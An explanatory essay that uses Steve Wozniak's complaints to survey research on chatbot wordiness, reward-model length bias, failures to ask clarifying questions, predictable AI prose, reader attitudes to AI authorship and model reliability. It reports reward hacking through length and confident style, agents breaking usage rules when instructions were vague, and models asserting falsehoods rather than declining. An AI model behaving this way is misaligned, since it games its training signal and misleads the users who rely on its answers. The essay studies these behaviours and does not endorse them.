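All of this is old by AI standards, and researchers have since tried several fixes. One was to correct the tests. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a model judges pairs of answers, now has a version that removes the estimated effect of length from the result. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this correction raised the test's agreement with human ratings on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98. Developers who rely on the corrected test have less reason to release a wordy model.

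Others corrected the reward models for length bias, sometimes too much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school math problems. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and the same answer padded to nearly 480 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the two correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

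None of the five models did. The oldest favored padded answers, as in 2023, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes so much lower that a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers and ended up with a bias toward short ones. A chatbot trained against such a model might give Wozniak the shorter answers he would like, but those answers would not necessarily explain the difference.

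Penalizing length during training can also create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as answers grew longer. The answers got shorter, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training itself.

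A reward model can reward several superficial features at once. If developers correct it so that longer answers no longer score higher, the chatbot can still raise its score by sounding sure. Developers usually test such a correction on a fixed set of existing answers, but this shift shows up only in what a chatbot writes after being trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on these corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

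Excess length therefore remained common in 2026. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 chatbots on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some asked for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, or for one line of code. Others, such as "help", were too vague to answer, and the ideal reply was a brief request for more information.

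For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest adequate reply and counted how many more characters each chatbot used. The typical excess was about ten times greater for the wordiest chatbots than for the tersest. This gap suggests that wordiness comes largely from developers' choices. It also means Wozniak's impression would have depended a good deal on which chatbot he tried.

Borisov and colleagues also describe an argument from earlier research that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. This fits Wozniak's complaint well. He granted that the details were useful, and a rater comparing two answers to somebody else's question might well have rewarded them.

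### Questions that leave something out

Wozniak gave CNN a slightly different account, in which the answer missed the one word that was key to his question. The question itself may be part of the problem here. A question is underspecified when its words allow more than one reasonable reading. Someone who asks about modems and routers may be deciding what to buy, or may want to know how a network works. Tone of voice can show which word matters, but typed text usually lacks that clue.

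Underspecified questions are common even in tests where each question is meant to have one right answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), whose title is itself an underspecified question, used a language model to sort the questions in several well-known tests. The model labeled about 16% of the questions in one test as underspecified, and more than half in another. Leading models did markedly worse on those questions, but improved when the researchers reworded them without changing the correct answers. Some errors that look like a lack of knowledge therefore come from guessing wrong about what the questioner meant.

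A person who is unsure what a question means can ask for clarification. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how often chatbots do this. They compared real chatbot conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection, with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The researchers checked a language model's labels against their own on a sample, then used the model to label the purpose of each message.

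The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages. The researchers define over-responding as giving more than the user reasonably asked for. The chatbots did this in 45% of their messages, and the humans who played the assistant did it in 5% of theirs. Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of their messages and the human assistants in 3%.

The low rate of clarification is weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks, because the humans playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in just 2% of their messages. Shaikh and colleagues say that people clarify three times as often as chatbots, but the people in that comparison were the chatbots' users, who had confusing answers to sort out. The human assistants added less than chatbots did, and their users had less to correct. MultiWOZ also covers simple errands such as booking a hotel, where there is less to misunderstand,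 and the researchers warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

They then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some call for a plain answer. For the rest, the researchers decided, based on how users tended to continue, that the chatbot should first ask what the user meant or offer a follow-up question. Choosing among these three responses at random would score 33%. The models averaged 23%. They responded as the test required to 96% of the messages that called for a plain answer, but to only about 2% of the others.

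The test is strict. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarifying, though many people who typed it would be content with a list of common causes. The models tested were also from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score shows a strong tendency to answer at once, but it doesn't measure how often this does harm.

### What happens when the details come later

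Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the harm on tasks with checkable answers. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of work, including writing code, solving math problems and summarizing documents, and split each one into pieces. In one math problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants to know when he will have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight, and the numbers follow one message at a time.

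A simulated user, itself a language model, fed the pieces to 15 models. Each model also received every instruction whole and as a single list of all the pieces. The researchers ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information came in pieces, though a figure caption in the paper gives the drop as 35%. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one list, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

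The models could still do the work. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's best and worst runs on the same instruction. The best runs were 16% worse than before, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. The same request could get a good result or a useless one, depending on how the conversation happened to go.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" traces the failures to four habits. The models offered complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on those answers even after new information had contradicted them. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones between. They also wrote such long answers that their own assumptions distracted them from what the user had said. Longer answers contain more guesses, which can cause errors later in the conversation. Two models that work through a problem before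 replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and such models wrote answers about a third longer.

The researchers think they probably underestimated the problem, because their simulated user always supplied everything needed by the end, and a real user may not. On the other hand, few people give a request one fact at a time. A smaller experiment partly answers that objection, because the two models it tested became unreliable even when the instruction was split across just two messages.

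Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is misreading what the user wants, not a lack of skill. The results of Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, suggest the same. They trained small models to respond to a request split across several messages as they would to the whole request in one, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Developers can apparently train away most of the fault, at least in small models, but Chen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that frontier models still had it.

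### Do newer models ask what the user meant?

Models can often tell that a question is ambiguous but still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when simply asked to answer.

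Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were less aware of ambiguity than they seemed. They still judged questions ambiguous far more often than they asked the user to clarify. That gap grew when the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, which made the models even less likely to ask. Chatbots that search the web before they reply may have the same weakness.

Su and Cardie blame the incentives in training. If raters score a direct answer higher than a question, the model learns to answer instead of asking. Benchmarks strengthen this incentive because, according to *When and What to Ask* (2026), most judge only the final answer and ignore whether asking first would have improved it.

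*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the most recent measurement of this kind, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous questions. The researchers listed each question's possible meanings and assigned one to a simulated user, which corrected wrong guesses and answered relevant questions but volunteered nothing else. They called a conversation clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question.

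On general knowledge questions, about 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and about 31% of Claude's were clean. On requests for charts, fewer than 20% were clean for either model. The researchers tested every meaning of each general knowledge question, 3,649 meanings for 1,142 questions, so a model that always answered immediately with one meaning could be right for only 31% of the meanings. Both models scored almost exactly that because they were guessing which meaning the user intended. Real users would get better results than the simulated user if most of them had the most common meaning in mind.

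Simply telling a model to ask questions did not solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but its conversations more than doubled in length as it repeated itself and asked about things that did not matter. Only 25% of its conversations were clean. The best result, 39%, came from a more detailed instruction that Dutta and colleagues refined by studying where earlier conversations went wrong.

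Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, that models told to clarify either asked for clarification on every question or asked so vaguely that the reply did not help. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results often leveled off or got worse as a model asked more questions. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

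Developers also seem to have settled on different balances between asking too much and asking too little. In *LHAW* (2026), which tested models on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models more often asked too little, in 31% of theirs.

The stakes are higher when a model acts on a request instead of just replying. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out work in several steps with software tools. The share of tasks they completed fell by 57 percentage points when the researchers made the goal vague or left it out.

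That figure needs careful interpretation because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as having failed to finish. More troubling, when the instructions left out or blurred the rules about what an agent could touch, the agents finished nearly as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen. But the result still shows that finishing a task is poor evidence that the model understood the request.

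Models released since these tests may ask better questions. None of the studies measured how often chatbots leave out a difference when asked for one, so it is unknown how common Wozniak's exact complaint is. The studies do show that the tendencies behind it, answering immediately and saying too much, persisted across several generations of models.

### Is a follow-up question enough?

Wozniak might have gotten a direct answer by asking again more specifically. "Tell me in one sentence what a router does that a modem doesn't" leaves little room for two separate descriptions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, clearer wording improved the answers. In Dutta and colleagues' study, conversations lasted fewer than two exchanges on average, so one correction was usually enough to settle what the simulated user meant. But that user always knew exactly what was missing and said so,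 which most people don't do.

How a person asks again also matters. Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of reminding a model of what the user had already said, with these average scores on four of their tasks:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
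| One piece per message, with everything repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per message, with everything so far repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered only about half of what the models had lost, because the earlier wrong answers were still part of the conversation. The researchers therefore advise people to start a new conversation and put the whole request into the first message. Misunderstandings also tended to lead to more misunderstandings in real conversations. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, some of them left over from an earlier session. Shaikh and colleagues found that after one such message, the chance that the next would be another was 30%.

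Wozniak would presumably say that a person would not have needed the second question, much as he said of Siri in 2024. Users rarely corrected human assistants, which gives him some support, though only for simple errands.

His case is strongest for the question about A and B. "What is the difference?" clearly calls for a comparison, and even a stranger who knew nothing about Wozniak would understand that. A chatbot that only describes A and B has not answered the question, and the user should not have to reword it.

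Wozniak's complaint is weaker for the question that depended on one key word. People who understand such a question at once often know the speaker, hear which word he stresses, or remember what he was just talking about. A stranger who received the same typed question might also pick the wrong word, but would probably reply in a sentence or two, so Wozniak would notice the mistake much sooner than he would from a page of clear explanations.

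## Why does AI writing seem dry, and do readers want a human author?

On CNN, Wozniak complained that the things he reads sound "too dry and too perfect", then said he wanted "something from a human being". Researchers test these two complaints separately. To judge the quality of AI prose, they ask readers to choose between a human text and an AI text without saying who wrote either. To learn whether readers care who wrote a text, they show everyone the same words and change only the author's name. Readers often choose the AI text when they don't know its source, but they tend to rate a text lower when told a machine wrote it.

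### How training makes prose predictable

A model trained only to predict text can write in many styles, because many people wrote the text it learned from. Post-training narrows that range. Researchers call it "mode collapse" when a model keeps giving its most typical answer even though others would be just as good.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. To see whether raters do too, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers used two large models without post-training to measure how predictable each answer was. Raters tended to call the more predictable answer more helpful. Some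 of them may have preferred clearer writing, since equally correct answers can still differ in quality.

A reward model trained on such ratings learns to add points for typical wording. Zhang and colleagues describe the result with a short formula. Let p be the probability of an answer before post-training, α the strength of the raters' taste for the typical, and β the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. Among answers of equal quality, the trained chatbot's probabilities are then proportional to

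p<sup>γ</sup>, where γ = 1 + α/β

In an invented example, someone asks for a metaphor about time. The original model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%, and all three metaphors are equally good. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, γ is 3, so we cube the three probabilities to get 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, then divide each by their total, 0.16, to get the new probabilities. The last column shows the result if developers halve the penalty, which raises γ to 5.

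| Time is a... | Before post-training | After, with γ = 3 | After, with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| Thief | 30% | 17% | 7% |
| Weaver | 20% | 5% | 1% |

No rater disliked the weaver. A mild preference for the familiar, applied whenever nothing else separated the answers, was enough to make it rare.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they asked a chatbot for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye." In all three examples they give, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold.

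Raters cannot be responsible for all of the narrowing, though. The researchers also measured how much one family of models' poems differed from one another at each stage of training. The original model scored 45.4% for variety, which fell to 20.8% after it learned to imitate example answers and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference training. Imitation does not always reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the effect depends on the model and the data, and some models end up more varied than the texts they learned from.

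This explains Wozniak's complaint that AI writing is "too perfect" better than his complaint that it is "too dry". Prose made of the most likely choices has few of the unusual ones that make a writer recognizable. But critics usually fault AI fiction for clichés and purple prose, not dryness. Wozniak was mostly asking factual questions, and a page of orderly facts can be dry without clichés.

### Do all chatbots write alike?

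If every developer trains toward typical answers, different chatbots may end up giving the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored pairs of answers for similarity, using software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers with the same meaning score close to 1.

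A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models used a river and a smaller group used a weaver. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

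*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither team gave people the same task, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well think of a river too.

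Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes chatbots look more repetitive than they usually are.

Chatbots also have distinct writing styles, even when they share ideas. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether frontier models could tell who had made each text in a collection of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which they could not have done if the prose were uniform. AI prose was therefore still recognizable in late 2026, at least to another AI.

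A reader who finds the answers too predictable can get more variety by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues told chatbots to write five answers and state the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied on their measure. The probabilities may not be necessary. People rated how different two jokes were on a four-point scale. The average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for jokes requested in a list and 3.01 for jokes requested in a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. For developers, the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several training methods that protect good but unusual answers.

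### What readers choose when they don't know the author

Readers may still enjoy a predictable text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI writing. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author being imitated, a description of the style and an outline of the content.

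The researchers also fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, each trained further on the complete works of one living author.

Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without names and chose the better written one. In separate trials they chose the one closer to the author's style. The MFA writers served as expert readers, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online served as general readers. They chose the AI passage this often:

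| | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbots | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary chatbots are converted from the study's odds ratios, using the method that reproduces its published percentages for the fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but it is less than threefold by the converted figures.

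Like the experts, Wozniak disliked the writing of ordinary chatbots. General readers slightly preferred the AI passages for quality, but their choices should carry less weight than one would expect from that many readers, because they barely agreed with one another about which passage was better.

Experts also favored the fine-tuned models' passages. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the ordinary chatbots' passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that the detector rated as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés had no measurable effect. The style that experts disliked therefore came from how companies train general-purpose chatbots, not from a limit on what a language model can write.

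The contest was somewhat unfair to the human writers. They had to imitate another author, so they couldn't use their own voices. The fine-tuned models had learned from complete works, while the instructions contained only 20 passages. Imitating an author for a page is also much easier than doing so for a novel.

The models in this study were from 2024. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterward. These are probably the same judgments counted another way, not a replication with a stronger result, because the design is the same and a majority vote among three experts per pair would give these percentages.

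The New York Times ran a larger test with a newer model in March 2026, the month of Wozniak's interviews. More than 86,000 readers took its blind quiz, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI-written text. The newspaper had asked an AI, Claude, to pick a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objected that Claude had therefore chosen the human samples too, that some were not especially good, and that many readers would recognize one of them. The participants were also self-selected. The quiz is decent evidence that many readers don't find short AI passages worse, though it is poor evidence that AI writes better than people.

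### What happens when readers know

Wozniak knew he was reading AI writing, and that alone could have lowered his opinion of it. Researchers call this the label effect, the change in how people rate a text when they are told whether a human or an AI wrote it.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, each participant described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some participants that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who believed a person had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

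The effect was modest, with the two groups' average empathy ratings differing by 0.34 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed in a human author would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Both groups liked the replies, giving them average ratings of 9.2 and 8.5 on a ten-point scale.

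The label's effect also depended on what the reply offered. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference when the AI was told to show that it understood the person's feelings, but a clear difference when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care about the person. Zhao found the same pattern.

Nautilus reports that 40% of participants were also willing to wait up to two years for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply immediately, though saying so in an experiment is easier than waiting. The other 60% took the chatbot's reply. Some people chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even if no reply followed.

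The effect is smaller and less certain for stories. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Readers rated writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it, mainly because it then seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

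*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for naming Claude as the author when 254 people each read one of two very short stories it had written. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human name on the story and 4.52 with Claude's. The sample was too small to distinguish this drop of about 4% from chance, but the drop is close to the one in the larger study, so the two results are compatible.

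The label did strongly change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about six. People who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew Claude had written it.

### Prejudice or a reasonable preference?

A reader who rates the same text lower because of the author's name looks prejudiced. The best evidence for that view comes from ratings of qualities of the text itself. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, and told half of them that ChatGPT was the author. Those readers found the story more predictable and less atmospheric than the others did. Changing the author's name doesn't make a plot more predictable, although a story's authenticity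 may depend on who wrote it.

The same readers did not act on their opinions. Abel and Johnson stopped the story halfway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the end, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Those who thought they were reading ChatGPT offered practically the same money and time as those who thought they were reading Brown. This was true even among the roughly 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. They had already read half the story, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed their preference for human writing.

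People outside the laboratory also choose AI fiction knowingly. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations it examined involved generating fiction, from original stories to role-play.

Two further results suggest that the label works as a stereotype. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI. They marked it down just as much when they thought a doctor and an AI had produced it together, even though a person had then supposedly attended to the case. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge literary passages under true and false labels. The people favored passages labeled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and the AI models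 favored them by 34.3. A wish for human attention presumably doesn't explain the models' preference. They probably picked up a common opinion about machine writing from the text they trained on.

Preferring a human author can be reasonable because a message of sympathy also contains information about its sender. If a friend spends half an hour writing to someone who is grieving, that time is evidence that the friend cares. The same sentences from a chatbot would not be, so the grieving person can reasonably value the friend's letter more even if the wording is identical.

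Rubin and colleagues' findings fit this account well. The label made the most difference when the reply expressed care, which depends on the sender's state of mind, and hardly any when the reply only had to show understanding. People also found a supposedly human reply less supportive the more they suspected that an AI had helped with it, though Zhao's smaller study could not confirm this. Those who were willing to wait just for a person to read their story could not have been judging the quality of anyone's writing. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Anat Perry, one of the researchers, as saying that people want to feel that another human "truly understands, feels with them, and cares".

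A human author is not a guarantee of care, because people can write carelessly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between truthfully labeled replies from humans and ChatGPT, and they usually chose the human ones. Yet when they chose the AI's replies, they rated them as better, more comforting and even more effortful. In the first study, the human replies came from five students who each had to answer 20 imaginary misfortunes twice, so some may well have sounded tired. Readers apparently want a person's attention and notice when they get little of it.

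Better wording can also make up for the lack of a human author. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate. The AI's replies were better written, but the AI label made people feel less heard by about as much as the better writing had made them feel more heard.

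When a label changes how predictable readers find a story, prejudice therefore seems a better explanation than reasonable preference. It seems more reasonable for a label to change how much they value a message of sympathy. Wozniak's wish for a human being falls between these cases. Who wrote a plain answer about A and B should matter little, but he also wanted a thinking person behind the reply, as in a conversation, and that is a reasonable thing to want.

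### What could better models change?

Better models could fix the dry, perfect prose Wozniak complained about, and for some readers they already have. When an older model was fine-tuned on one author's books, at a median cost of $81 including the writing itself, experts preferred its short passages to those of trained writers. Companies have less reason to change their ordinary chatbots, because the typical phrasing that bored the experts did not put off general readers and tends to please raters. Wozniak might also still find AI prose dry as long as he knew its source, because knowing that an AI wrote something may itself make it seem drier.

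A better model still can't meet Wozniak's wish for something from a human being. A chatbot may come to write a perfect letter of sympathy, but no person will have spent an evening writing it. Readers might stop minding that, and Raj, Berg and Seamans leave open whether the penalty for AI writing will fade as such writing becomes common.

Better models could even make the wish for a human author harder to satisfy. Good prose used to be a fair sign of effort, but it is a weaker one now that a chatbot can produce it in seconds. If people discount a human reply when they suspect AI helped write it, then as chatbots write better, people who put in the effort themselves will more often fail to get credit for it.

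## How reliable are AI answers, and what can a few test questions show?

When Wozniak told Fox Business that he wanted "such reliable content every time", he combined several demands that researchers measure separately. Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. Consistency is how far a model gives equally good answers when someone repeats or rewords the same question. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A printed encyclopedia with a wrong date is consistent, since every reader gets the same date, but it is inaccurate on that point and gives the wrong date with no more sign of doubt than it gives the correct ones.

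By late 2026, frontier models could answer more factual questions correctly than a year earlier, and their stated confidence was a better guide to how often they were right. Their consistency had improved much less, and no model could answer correctly every time.

"Every time" is a strict standard for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps that fail independently, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time. A question about the difference between A and B is more like a single step. If 99% of answers are good, someone who asks ten such questions a day would get a bad answer about every ten days. Many people would accept that error rate, but it doesn't meet Wozniak's standard if he is taken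 literally.

### How much do the best models get wrong?

Artificial Analysis is an independent company that compares AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models can recall facts from fields such as business, health, law and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer wrong answers and had the best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini scored 54 and Fable scored 46.

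The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and it gives the share of those on which the model stated something false instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Carbon's rate was 11%, but far fewer than 11% of its answers were false. If a is the share it got right, the share it got wrong is 0.11 × (1 − a), and the net score requires that a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54. That makes a about 0.59. The same kind of arithmetic for Fable gives this comparison:

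| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon's answers were more reliable. Leaving aside partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were correct, compared with about 76% of Fable's. A model can also be too cautious. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have put it in the top three.

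These figures make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. When Artificial Analysis updated the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy. The test also measures recall, while many chatbots can look things up on the web. The models improved quickly. When the company introduced the test in late 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best net score then was 13.

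However, newer models do not always guess less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes canceled out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that another Anthropic model's hallucination rate similarly rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

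By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never responded that it didn't know the answer. GPT-6 Astra gave that response much more often, but it still stated a falsehood on about half of the questions it failed to get right.

### Does a second try go as well as the first?

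Asking each question once cannot show whether the answer would have been as good on another day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models attempt the same tasks five times each. The models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings.

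The researchers scored a task's consistency as (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, though Wozniak would presumably want both.

Consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in word choice wherever the developer allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting the same task.

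An agent can look impressive or unreliable depending on what the tester counts. If it succeeds on 80% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 99.97%, and one good run is enough for a demonstration. But a person who wants reliable content every time needs all five to succeed, and the chance of that is 33%.

The researchers also reworded the agents' requests without changing their meaning, as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Some models did noticeably worse on the new wording, though the newest frontier models had improved modestly. Surprisingly, the agents coped better with software tools that broke down than with rephrased instructions. Wozniak's complaint about the one word that AI overlooks is a different problem, but both suggest that the wording of a request can matter more than a user would expect.

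Calibration improved more than consistency did. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was and compared its answer with the result. Recent models, especially Claude models, were clearly better calibrated than older ones.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping its user spot wrong answers. If it is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its wrong answers carry the same confidence as its right ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore checked whether agents were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed. Recent models had generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest had become worse.

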